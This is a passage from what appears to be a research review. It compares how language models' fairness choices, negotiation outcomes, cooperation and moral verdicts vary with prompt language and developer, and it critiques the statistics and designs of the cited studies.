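These results don't show whether language or developer matters more, because Sinha and colleagues averaged them over all twelve pairings of models. The 5-point drop in Punjabi offers could mean that every model offered 5 points less, or that one model offered 21 points less and the other three did not change. Their descriptions of individual models in the haggling game suggest that such differences can be large. In English, GPT-4o gained 19 to 20 units as a seller and GPT-3.5 Turbo gained less than 1, although both come from OpenAI. Changing the language moved the overall average by about 1 unit.

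### Choosing between two allocations in English and Korean

*Cross-Linguistic Moral Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), a Korea University study in the journal *Electronics*, found larger gaps between languages. It tested one model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six choices from an experiment with human participants that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002. Each choice was between two ways of paying the model and another person. The researchers asked each question 100 times in English and 100 times in Korean, keeping the amounts in US dollars.

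The table gives the percentage choosing the first allocation. The other person's payment comes first in each pair.

| First allocation | Second allocation | People | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400, $400 | $750, $400 | 31 | 54 | 18 |
| $0, $800 | $400, $400 | 78 | 99 | 90 |
| $800, $200 | $0, $0 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| $200, $700 | $600, $600 | 27 | 36 | 92 |
| $300, $600 | $700, $500 | 67 | 100 | 78 |
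| $400, $400 | $750, $375 | 52 | 96 | 72 |

The model's answers differed significantly between languages in every choice except the third, where almost every answer avoided leaving both people with nothing. The widest gap was 56 points. When the model could give up $100 to make both payments $600, it usually did so in English and almost never in Korean.

The researchers' figures only partly support their conclusion that Korean prompts brought out self-interest and English prompts favoured equality. The languages differed significantly in five choices, four of which put the model's own money at stake. The English answers were more selfish in three of those four, and the Korean answers were more selfish only in the one with the 56-point gap.

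The Korean answers are also hard to interpret as a consistent attitude to fairness. In both the fourth and the fifth choice, the model can give up $100 so that the other person gains $400. In the fourth this makes the two equal, while in the fifth it leaves the model $200 behind. With the envy parameter α and guilt parameter β of the Fehr-Schmidt function, the sacrifice changes the model's utility by

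fourth choice: 500β − 100

fifth choice: 300β − 200α − 100

As long as neither parameter is negative, the first figure is at least as large as the second, so a player should make the sacrifice at least as readily in the fourth choice as in the other. People made it at rates of 73 percent in the fourth choice and 33 percent in the other, and the model in English at 64 percent and 0. In Korean the order was reversed, at 8 percent and 22. No fixed levels of envy and guilt would produce that order, but a misleading phrase or a failure to compare the payments might.

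The study also tried to reduce the gaps by giving the model a persona, a short description of a person with a professional background. It used 10,000 personas from ten fields, including law, economics and engineering, and they account for 1.2 million of the 1,201,200 answers. With personas, the average gap between the languages fell from 25 points to 9.

The model's answers in the two languages became more alike, but not closer to people's answers. In the fourth choice, the average share of answers keeping the $700 rose from 36 to 84 percent in English and fell from 92 to 77 percent in Korean, while 27 percent of people kept it. The experiment did not test an irrelevant text of similar length, so something other than the personas' professional content may have narrowed the gap between the languages.

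The experiment used only one model, so it cannot show whether another developer's model would have the same gaps, or whether changing the model would affect the results more than changing the language.

### Price negotiations with newer models

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, ran the same negotiations in English and Korean with two models, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Flash. Two copies of a model, each with a private target price, haggled over twelve items from Craigslist. Some buyers had instructions to be cooperative or headstrong, and some sellers needed cash quickly. Each model played 432 negotiations. The table gives the percentage that ended in a deal.

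| | English | Korean | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 52.5 | 77.3 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 34.7 | 48.6 | 13.9 |
| Model gap | 17.8 | 28.7 | |

Changing the language made about as much difference here as changing the model. The estimate for Qwen is less certain because its margin of error reaches zero. With both models, though, buyers' opening offers barely differed between the languages, and sellers conceded more in Korean.

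Agreed prices were lower in Korean as well, but the averages are hard to compare because the language also changed which negotiations ended in a deal. The comparison is fairer for Gemini's cooperative buyers, since nearly all of them reached a deal in both languages. On a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 100 the seller's, their average price for the same goods was 94 in English and 70 in Korean when the seller was in no hurry, and 75 in English and 43 in Korean when the seller needed cash.

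### Five models in five languages

The design that best compares the two factors uses a prisoner's dilemma instead of a division task. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round version with five models in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Two copies of the same model played two suspects under interrogation. Each received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if they betrayed each other. If only one betrayed, that player received no penalty and the other received 10. The researchers also multiplied these penalties by ten values from 0.01 to 1,000, which should make no difference to a player who cares only about the penalties.

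The game measures cooperation, not division. A player who betrays the other may want a larger share or may fear betrayal, so these results provide little evidence of which splits a model considers fair. But they show how much behaviour varies with the model and the language when every model plays in every language.

The table gives the percentage of decisions to cooperate, averaged over the ten penalty sizes. The averages are worked out from rounded results.

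| | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 41 | 43 | 24 | 57 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (OpenAI) | 80 | 66 | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 71 | 73 | 76 | 71 | 84 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 46 | 37 | 47 | 46 | 42 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 74 | 80 | 84 | 60 | 59 |
| Average | 62 | 60 | 57 | 58 | 55 |

Two models prompted in the same language differ by about 21 points on average, roughly twice the difference of about 11 points when one model is prompted in two languages.

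Han and colleagues calculated an average for each of 250 combinations of model, language and penalty size, then estimated how much of the variation among these averages came from each source. The model accounted for 45.4 percent and the language for 1.5 percent. Another 17.0 percent came from the interaction between the two, meaning that a language affected some models differently from others. Most of the rest involved penalty size.

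The 1.5 percent figure measures only the effect that a language has on all the models together, and the effects on individual models largely cancel out. Switching from English to Vietnamese lowered GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation by 23 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 18, but raised Grok 4.20's by about 10. The average over the five models moved by only 5 points, though a user of one model could notice a large change.

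The effect of language also depended on the size of the penalties. With the smallest penalties, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more often in French (75 percent) than in English (45 percent), but with the original penalties it cooperated more often in English (86 percent) than in French (55 percent). An experiment with a single set of payoffs could therefore have found the model about 30 points more cooperative in either language. The division experiments in several languages mostly used one set of amounts, so they may have the same weakness.

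The 45.4 percent measures differences between models, not companies, because the main comparison includes only one model from each developer. Han and colleagues also tested a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but reported it separately because Google had marked it as a preview. In Vietnamese, it cooperated about 54 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for Google's other model. This 22-point gap between two Google models is as large as the average gap between models in the main comparison.

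This experiment used the software and prompts from *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had run the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game in the same five languages in February 2025, using Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an OpenAI model that the paper calls both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They scored each model on how much its results varied between languages, and Mistral Large varied most. The scores are relative. The most variable model always gets 1, even if its results hardly differ between languages, so the scores cannot be compared with the size of the gaps between models.

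### Cultural norms, weaker competence and translation

A language effect could arise because text in each language reflects the norms of the people who write it. A model answering in Korean would then draw on Korean attitudes to sharing. If so, changing the prompt language should shift different models' answers in the same direction, and the shift should resemble a difference between human populations.

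The prisoner's dilemma results count against a strong version of this, at least for cooperation. All five models have presumably learned from Vietnamese text, but prompting in Vietnamese made two of them much less cooperative and one more cooperative. Post-training could hide a shared norm, so the results do not exclude a weaker influence. The Korean negotiations fit the cultural explanation better, since models from different countries conceded more as sellers, but this evidence comes from only two models.

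No team compared these language gaps with gaps between speakers of those languages given the same task. Sinha and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about Indian speakers from their results. The *Electronics* study offers a cultural explanation, although its only human data come from the experiment by Charness and Rabin. The researchers acknowledge that selfish answers in Korean seem odd for a culture often described as collectivist. They suggest that Korean collectivism applies within a group and not to strangers, such as the unnamed other person in the questions. This may be true of Koreans, but the study doesn't test it, because generous answers would have fitted the collectivist description just as well.

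A model may also be worse at some languages. Sinha and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. First offers varied more in the Indian languages than in English, and they varied most in Punjabi, where the standard deviation was 15.4 units, compared with 11.3 in English. Acceptance fell most in Gujarati and Punjabi, which probably make up less of the models' training text than Hindi does. The rules were in English, so the models cannot have misread a Gujarati version of them, but they could have misjudged an offer or argument that the other player made in Gujarati.

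Weaker competence explains the Korean negotiations less well. When neither the buyer nor the seller had special instructions, Eom and Khandwekar found that Gemini 3.6 Flash reached a deal 11 percent of the time in English and 50 percent in Korean. A model that was worse at Korean would presumably reach fewer deals in Korean. But a seller that concedes too easily is also bargaining badly, so the result is inconclusive. None of these experiments asked the models comprehension questions about the payoffs in each language, which would have tested competence directly.

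Translation is the hardest of the three explanations to exclude, and only Sinha and colleagues' main design comes close. The rules were identical, and the instructions for the three Indian languages differed only in the language's name. A mistranslated rule therefore cannot explain the gap between Hindi and Punjabi offers. The other experiments always changed the text along with the language.

Translation checks can miss errors. In the *Electronics* study, Gemini 2.0 Flash translated the questions, five more runs of the same model voted on the translations, and the model then compared a translation back into English with the original. If it misunderstood a Korean phrase, it could have missed the problem at every stage. Native speakers edited the FAIRGAME prompts, but Han and colleagues found that the Chinese and Arabic versions describe the payoffs as penalties and then tell the player to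 maximise a reward. They kept the mistake so that their prompts would match the published ones. This mistake cannot explain the differences between English, French and Vietnamese, which reach 23 points for one model, though those versions may have subtler problems.

A small difference in meaning between the prompts could also explain much of the gap between the English and Korean negotiations. Among the buyers and sellers without special instructions, 32 of the 36 English negotiations broke down, and in 28 of those the buyer walked away after treating its target price as a strict limit. In Korean, buyers walked away in only 13 of 36. If the Korean words for "target price" sound more like a hope than a limit, buyers would be more willing to continue. The number of deals would then differ even if the model judged the same prices to be fair in both languages.

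Eom and Khandwekar propose two ways to narrow down the cause. Researchers could vary the language of the instructions separately from the language of the conversation, and could pair a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller to see which side changes its behaviour. Using several independent translations into each language would also help. If the answers to two Korean versions of a question differ from each other as much as either differs from the answers to the English version, the wording is a more likely cause than the language.

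## Agreement between developers' models on moral verdicts

Researchers who give models moral dilemmas usually have them read a short story and give a verdict on whether someone acted permissibly, whether an excuse is reasonable, or who was at fault. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of such questions, measures how often the models' verdicts match one another or match people's. On two benchmarks from 2026, leading models from different developers gave the same verdict about nine times in ten. Models that agree this often on verdicts can still choose quite different splits.

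### Judging a split and choosing one

Suppose one of two siblings nursed their mother for years. One assistant sets the carer's minimum fair share of the estate at 50 percent, on the grounds that siblings should share equally. Another sets it at 70 percent because she did most of the work. A researcher asks both whether the carer's share is large enough, for every share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Although their minimums are 20 points apart, the assistants give the same verdict on 9 of the 11 shares, disagreeing only at 50 and 60. If the benchmark left out those two shares, they would agree on all the rest.

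Conversely, two models that would both propose an even split will disagree about a 45 percent share if only one of them accepts small departures from equality. A verdict score therefore depends heavily on how many questions fall near the point where a model's answer changes. Very small and very large shares, where Han and colleagues found the closest match between models and people, are far from that point.

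A model asked for a verdict does not have to work out an allocation, but the form of the question can distort its answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave 20 dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, reversing the question and the order of the options. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" whether it was asked if it approved of an action or if it opposed it. GPT-5.6-Luna leaned towards the affirmative verdict even after Huang had balanced the wording, order and labels.

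The models' underlying judgments were more consistent than this suggests. When the models gave their decisions in their own words and another model classified the answers, the classifications agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas. However, two models can appear to agree on a single yes-or-no question merely because both are biased towards the word "no".

### Five models on 100 scenarios

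*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, May 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B on 100 English-language scenarios, including trolley problems, taboos, policy dilemmas and cases that differed only in who was involved. Each model judged each scenario three times with extended reasoning off (or, for Gemini, set to the minimum) and three times with it on. Madur compared the majority verdicts.

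Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 without extended reasoning and 0.79 with it. Without extended reasoning, two models agreed on about 90 percent of scenarios on average, compared with about 56 percent expected by chance, so the high agreement is not just the result of one answer dominating. Claude and GPT-5.5 had a kappa of about 0.84 in both modes, and almost every other pair was well above 0.5.

All five models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios when extended reasoning was off. For example, all five would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, but only Gemini would push a stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Gemini's answer seems to reflect a real difference in view, because Huang also found that Gemini 3 Flash ranked dilemmas differently from the other models, however the question was worded.

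On the 21 disputed scenarios, alpha was 0.08, close to chance. Low agreement is expected here because Madur put scenarios in this group when the models disagreed about them. Five models form ten pairs, and a single dissenter disagrees with the other four, so at most six pairs can agree on a disputed scenario. The average was 5.4, which implies that one model stood alone in 15 of the scenarios and the models split three to two in the other 6.

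Madur lists each model's verdict for 13 of the disputed scenarios. The table shows on how many of the 13 each pair agreed.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | | | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | | | | 10 |

The two Chinese models agreed with each other most often. On flag desecration and the sale of body parts, the three American models answered "permissible" and the two Chinese models did not. But in two trolley problems, one with a looped track and one with a choice between a child and adults, Gemini gave the same answer as the Chinese models, while Claude and GPT-5.5 gave a different one. The comparison uses only 13 scenarios, which Madur singled out because the models disagreed on them, and these are too few to support a conclusion about countries.

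Extended reasoning seemed to increase agreement among the models on the disputed scenarios. The average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7, and alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23. Madur treats the increase as suggestive because it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

Some of the original disagreements were probably due to chance, so scenarios chosen for disagreement should show more agreement on a second run, with or without extended reasoning. Scenarios chosen for unanimity should show slightly less agreement, and 4 of the 79 were no longer unanimous. The overall alpha barely changed. A second run without extended reasoning would have shown how much of the change the reasoning caused.

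### Cases that divide people and cases that divide models

Madur says moral philosophy already treats the disputed scenarios as contested, and mentions ticking-bomb torture, gene editing, predictive policing and autonomous weapons. None of these four is on the published list of disputed scenarios. Nine of the ten contemporary policy dilemmas produced a unanimous verdict, so the models can evidently agree on questions that divide people.

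*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when it sorted dilemmas by how much people disagreed. It used 1,618 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users judge whether the writer behaved badly, and compared the proportion of users who found the behaviour acceptable with the proportion of a model's answers that did. For the ten models tested, most of them now old, the two proportions were close when nearly all users agreed. When users were almost evenly divided, the proportions for OpenAI's models differed from those for users by about 34 percentage points.

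Part of that decline is arithmetic, because a model that always gives the majority verdict will be 5 points off when 95 percent of people agree and 45 points off when 55 percent do. In the most divided cases, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". Several models that do this will agree with one another on the cases that most divide people. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar tendency in self-driving-car dilemmas, where larger models express almost fixed preferences while people's answers are more graded.

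A model can also disagree with itself in ambiguous cases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave dilemmas from the same forum to four models released in 2024 and early 2025. When they changed only the structure of the prompt, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, a model gave the same verdict 67.6 percent of the time. The models chose among five verdicts, and the sample deliberately included a larger share of unusual verdicts than the forum does, so this figure is not directly comparable to Madur's 90 percent. But it shows that two models could easily appear to disagree because researchers phrased the task differently.

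The disagreements Madur reports are harder to dismiss in this way because all five models received the same prompt, and each model changed its verdict between repetitions on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked people and models for reasons as well as verdicts. They selected 500 short items from ETHICS, an established benchmark, with 100 from each of five areas of morality. Three people and seven models judged each item. The three leading models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The other four were smaller models that anyone can download, two of them Google's Gemma models and two Slovenian models built on Gemma.

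The leading models agreed with one another slightly more than people did. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 91 percent of the time on average, compared with 88 percent for pairs of people. Fleiss' kappa was 0.82 for the models and 0.76 for the people.

In three of the five areas, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list. The table shows how closely those reasons matched. In the row where respondents could choose several moral principles, the figure is the number of principles that two respondents both chose, as a percentage of those that either chose. In the other two rows, it is how often two respondents chose the same reason.

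| | Between people | Between leading models | Between smaller models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing | 42 | 69 | 57 | 35 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 27 | 48 | 30 | 24 |
| Why an excuse fails or succeeds | 63 | 77 | 52 | 54 |
| Reason in justice items | 73 | 76 | 57 | 65 |

These figures are lower than those for verdicts partly because a list of ten principles leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between two verdicts. It is more useful to compare the figures within each row. The leading models agreed with one another about reasons more than people agreed with one another, and much more than the models agreed with people. Russo and colleagues likewise found that ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82 percent of the values in their models' explanations, while people's ten most common values made up only 35 percent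 of the values in theirs.

The leading models' advantage over people almost disappears on the justice items, which ask whether someone's view of what they deserve, or how they should be treated, is reasonable. Gemini matched the majority of people on 88 percent of these items, ChatGPT on 85 and Claude on 82, which was Claude's lowest score in any area. The smaller models scored between 73 and 81. In one item, a seller claims to deserve a customer's recommendation for selling him a nice truck. All three people accepted the claim, but the three leading models rejected it.

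People gave "deserved" as their reason in 52 percent of justice answers and "not deserved" in 37 percent, compared with 44 and 46 percent for the leading models. Machidon and colleagues interpret this as greater caution among the models about what people deserve. But anyone who accepts a claim that someone deserves something will usually choose "deserved", and anyone who rejects it will usually choose "not deserved", so these reasons mostly repeat the verdict. They don't show whether a model thinks effort, need or an earlier promise justifies the claim, which would matter for dividing an inheritance.

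Another item shows more clearly that people and models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. A driver who is supposed to pay at a toll booth refuses "because I stole this car". All three people and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the toll, while all the models called it morally wrong. If the driver instead refused because the car is blue, irrelevance would still be a reason to reject the excuse, but the wrongness of theft would not.

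The two assistants advising the siblings will likewise both say that 20 percent is too little for the carer, one because it is less than an equal share and the other because it ignores her work. If her brother then offers 50 percent, only the first assistant will call that fair. A benchmark that included only the 20 percent offer would have shown complete agreement.

Models that give the same verdict for the same reason in one case may still reason differently in another. In Madur's lever scenario, all five models gave the same verdict and described their reasoning as utilitarian, meaning that it aimed at the best overall outcome. In the footbridge scenario, where the numbers of deaths are the same, four of them switched to reasoning about duties and rights, while Gemini kept to utilitarian reasoning.

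### Consistency tests on 39 older models

An earlier experiment asked a more basic question, whether models had stable moral preferences to compare at all. For Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, 39 models available in October 2024 rated five statements from 0 to 5. The statements said that it is morally acceptable to:

- withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings;
- let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient;
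- use personal data without consent for a large social benefit;
- accept some risk to a few people to save many;
- restrict individual autonomy to improve general welfare.

Each model gave one free answer, then went through 160 rounds, choosing in each from up to 100 preset combinations of five ratings. The combinations met a different constraint in each round, so moving one rating in a given direction usually meant compromising on another. Economists study shoppers' preferences in the same way, by observing what they buy as prices change.

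A consistent model that chooses one set of ratings over another should not reveal the opposite preference, either directly or through a chain of other choices. Seror measured how closely each model met this condition and compared the result with those of 1,000 simulations that chose at random from the same options. A model passed at the 5 percent level if no more than 5 percent of the simulations were at least as consistent.

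Only seven of the 39 models made choices that could be distinguished from random at the test's significance level: a GPT-4 preview, Claude 3 Sonnet, an experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen1.5-110B and Mixtral 8x22B. About two would be expected to pass this test by chance. The models that did not pass included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A few models chose "Option 1" every time.

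Seror then measured how similar the seven models were to one another. 500 times, a program drew 20 answers from each model and sorted the models into groups whose pooled answers were consistent enough to have come from a single set of preferences. Two models' similarity is the percentage of repetitions that put them in the same group, and it ranged from 24 to 48 percent. Seror gives the average as about 30 percent, but the published figures for the 21 pairs average 35 percent.

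Seror concludes that the models share a core of moral reasoning. These percentages cannot support that conclusion without a baseline, because sorting seven models into a few groups always puts some of them together. If the groups have four, two and one members, 7 of the 21 pairs (33 percent) share a group even when the models are assigned at random. Seror does not report results from running the procedure on random answers, which would show how low similarity can go, or on seven samples from one model, which would show how high.

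Differences between the pairs are more informative. Claude 3 Sonnet, the Gemini model and Qwen1.5-110B came from three companies, yet each had a similarity of 48 percent with the other two. Meta's two Llama models had a similarity of 24 percent with each other, tied for the lowest. Seror points out that two models with a high similarity may still have made different decisions, because different choices can fit the same preferences. None of the five statements concerns dividing a resource, so the results don't show how these models would split one.

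### From verdicts to splits

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) is the closest test of moral verdicts and allocation on the same models. It gave 12 models stories about two patients who need a transplant when only one kidney is available. One patient has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or, in some versions, poor diet. When asked whether that patient was responsible for the behaviour, the models gave an average rating of 4.43 on a five-point scale, and people gave 4.42.

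People and models then disagreed about who should get the kidney. About 68 percent of people chose the patient without the harmful habit. Models using extended reasoning did so 9 percent of the time, and models without it 25 percent. Most models preferred to decide at random, and they also considered it more unfair than people did to decide based on the patient's behaviour. A lottery is the closest equivalent to evenly dividing something indivisible, so most models treated the patients equally, while most people decided by responsibility.

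Not all the models agreed. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the harmful habit, while GPT-5.4-mini chose the patient with the habit in about a fifth of its answers. The preference for a lottery also depends on the case. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku always allocated the kidney at random, but it gave a hip replacement to the non-smoker 85 percent of the time in a story where smoking would complicate the recovery. In an earlier kidney experiment, models rarely chose to flip a coin, and Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to differences between the scenarios.

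This is good evidence that a model can agree with people on a moral judgement but not on an allocation. Hosseini and colleagues compared the models mainly with people, so their results do not show whether two models that agree more often on verdicts also agree more often on allocations. A model's choice of one recipient also does not show how it would prefer to split money.

No published study appears to have compared how much the same models agree on moral verdicts with how much they agree on splits. Neuman and colleagues asked eight models for both, but collected only one offer from each.

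Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the only usable pair for comparing results across separate experiments. Both belong to the group of models whose verdicts matched 91 percent of the time in Machidon and colleagues' experiment. In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, the two made almost identical offers in the ultimatum game, but their offers differed by 15 points in the dictator game. No one could have predicted which result to expect in each game from how often the two models agree on verdicts.

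## Moral verdicts from one model in several languages

Madur's five models agreed on about nine verdicts in ten, but all the scenarios were in English. The same model may judge the same dispute differently in Hindi, just as models can split money differently when the prompt language changes.

The difference between the model's Hindi and English verdicts could again come from cultural views learned from Hindi text or from weaker competence in Hindi. Learning Hindi speakers' views would change its verdicts mainly on cases where Hindi and English speakers disagree, while weak Hindi would also cause errors on cases where they agree.

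### Thirteen models in six languages

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave models moral cases in English, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Hindi. The current version of the paper covers 13 publicly downloadable models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and AllenAI, including some from 2026.

ETHICS and MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 cases about breaking rules, have human answers in English, and CMoralEval has human answers in Chinese. Farid and colleagues machine-translated all three. UniMoral needed no translation because its creators collected scenarios and answers separately in each of the six languages.

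The table gives the models' average scores on UniMoral, CMoralEval and the justice section of ETHICS. The measure is weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly comparable to the share of answers that match the human ones. Guessing between two equally common answers would score about 0.5. The last two rows average the published scores of the individual models.

| | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
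|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMoral (local answers) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| CMoralEval (Chinese answers) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| ETHICS justice (English answers) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Nobody translated the UniMoral scenarios, so mistranslation cannot be the whole cause of the gap between 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi. It could still contribute, because the researchers wrote separate instructions for each language, and one unclear phrase in the Hindi instructions would affect every Hindi case.

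Farid and colleagues also point out that the models did no better in Chinese than in English on the Chinese benchmark. This is weaker evidence, because the four highest averages on that benchmark are all close to what guessing would give. The models hardly matched the Chinese answers in any language, so the order of the languages means little. (The paper ranks Russian first, though the published scores average slightly higher in English.)

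None of these scores directly measures whether a model gives the same verdict in two languages. Suppose English speakers consider a certain lie acceptable, Hindi speakers do not, and a model judges it acceptable in both languages. Its verdict is the same, but it counts as right in English and wrong in Hindi. A model could also match 75 percent of the human answers in each language but err on different cases, so that its verdicts differed on half of all cases.

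Farid and colleagues also counted how often verdicts differed between languages. On the English benchmarks, verdicts differed from the English ones in 18 percent of cases in Spanish, 20 percent in Russian and 21 percent in Chinese. On the Chinese benchmark, English and Chinese verdicts differed in 18 percent of cases. On UniMoral, verdicts in English, Spanish and Russian differed from one another in only 9 to 13 percent of cases, although the English and Russian scores were 18 points apart.

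Part of that 18-point gap may come from differences between the English and Russian speakers' own answers. The model's verdicts in the two languages differ in 13 percent of cases, so if the speakers had answered identically, its accuracy could differ by at most 13 points. This comparison is rough because the gap is measured in F1, not accuracy, and the paper does not explain how it paired scenarios that were collected separately in each language.

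### Why the Hindi scores are so low

The Hindi average combines two very different groups of models. On UniMoral, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.79 and 0.70 in Hindi, about the same as in English. The other eleven models scored between 0.13 and 0.35. Cultural content cannot easily explain such low scores, because the human answers came from Hindi speakers and a model that had learned their views should have scored well.

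Scores so far below 0.5 suggest a problem with how the models answered. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33 if that answer is right half the time, and about 0.14 if it is right 30 percent of the time. A model that swaps the codes for "yes" and "no" would also score below 0.5. The paper discusses one Hindi reply in which the researchers' program could not read a verdict.

The justice cases, which concern fair treatment and what people deserve, are the closest to questions about division, and they show the same problem.

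| Model | English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

Alibaba's 27B Qwen model did better in Hindi than in English, which is evidence against the idea that Hindi text taught the Qwen models a different view of what people deserve. Poor knowledge of Hindi doesn't fully explain the pattern either, because Google's smallest Gemma model scored 0.80 and the next size up 0.24. OLMo-2-32B, which AllenAI trained mainly on English, scored 0.84 on the Hindi justice cases but 0.13 on UniMoral in Hindi. Such large swings between similar models and tasks look more like trouble with the instructions or the answer format than like a moral outlook.

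In one justice case, someone stops exercising with their trainer because the trainer, who has been overworking, is taking a break. The model rated this explanation reasonable in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish but unreasonable in Arabic. Its justification in Arabic was that the trainer could no longer train effectively. That is a reason to stop, so the verdict contradicts the justification and probably reflects a mistake rather than an Arabic view of fairness.

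### Explanations and training text

Farid and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning varied less between languages than their verdicts did. They used Llama 3.3 70B to label the moral theories in explanations written by Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was most common. The explanations also followed similar steps in all six languages.

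This comparison is between one model's explanations and thirteen models' verdicts. The instructions also made similar reasoning across languages more likely. For the utilitarian part of ETHICS, the Hindi prompt described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics, and the prompts for other parts named duties, justice or virtue. A model that follows such instructions will use similar theories in every language, regardless of what it learned from text in each language.

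The researchers also compared the models' choices on UniMoral with the moral values that the people who answered the scenarios had reported in a questionnaire. Concern for care did not predict the models' choices in any language, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi no value did. Concern for fairness was negatively associated with the choices in English and positively in Spanish. This is little evidence that the models had absorbed each community's values, though weak links would be hard to detect with 194 scenarios per language.

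To find out whether the answers repeated training text, Farid and colleagues used OLMoTrace, which searches a model's training data for exact matches with its output. They applied it to OLMo-2-32B, whose training data is searchable, and traced 26,382 answers in English, 6,072 in Chinese on CMoralEval, and 970 on UniMoral in the other five languages. About 3 percent of the text in the English answers matched training text, and on UniMoral the share ranged from about 2 percent in Hindi to 4 percent in Russian. The share was equally low in correct and incorrect answers.

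Farid and colleagues infer that the model generalises from its training text rather than copying moral judgments from it. This is plausible, but the low percentages are weak evidence for it because the tool's settings seem to have capped this measure at 5 percent. They also note that only about 1 percent of the matching text was in the verdict, but the verdict was usually a single digit, so it contained almost nothing to match.

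Most of the matching web pages were in the same language as the answer: 97 percent for English, 89 for Chinese and 85 for Spanish. This doesn't show that the model drew on local moral views. The most frequent sources for the Chinese answers included essay-writing services for students and articles about video games, which suggests that many matches were stock phrases. Farid and colleagues also warn that a match does not prove that a page influenced the verdict.

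### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

A model given a case in Chinese usually also reasons about it in Chinese. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the effects of the two languages by also pairing Chinese stories with English reasoning and English stories with Chinese reasoning. They asked models whether the writer had acted wrongly in 847 personal conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 cases adapted from CMoralEval. Nine models, each from a different developer, completed all four combinations.

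The table shows the average effect of changing one language while the other stayed the same. The last two rows are averages of the published figures for the individual models.

| | Story language | Reasoning language |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of "wrong" verdicts, Reddit cases (points) | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Change in the rate of "wrong" verdicts, Chinese cases (points) | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| Individual verdicts that changed, Reddit cases (%) | 18.3 | 17.8 |
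| Individual verdicts that changed, Chinese cases (%) | 16.1 | 13.1 |

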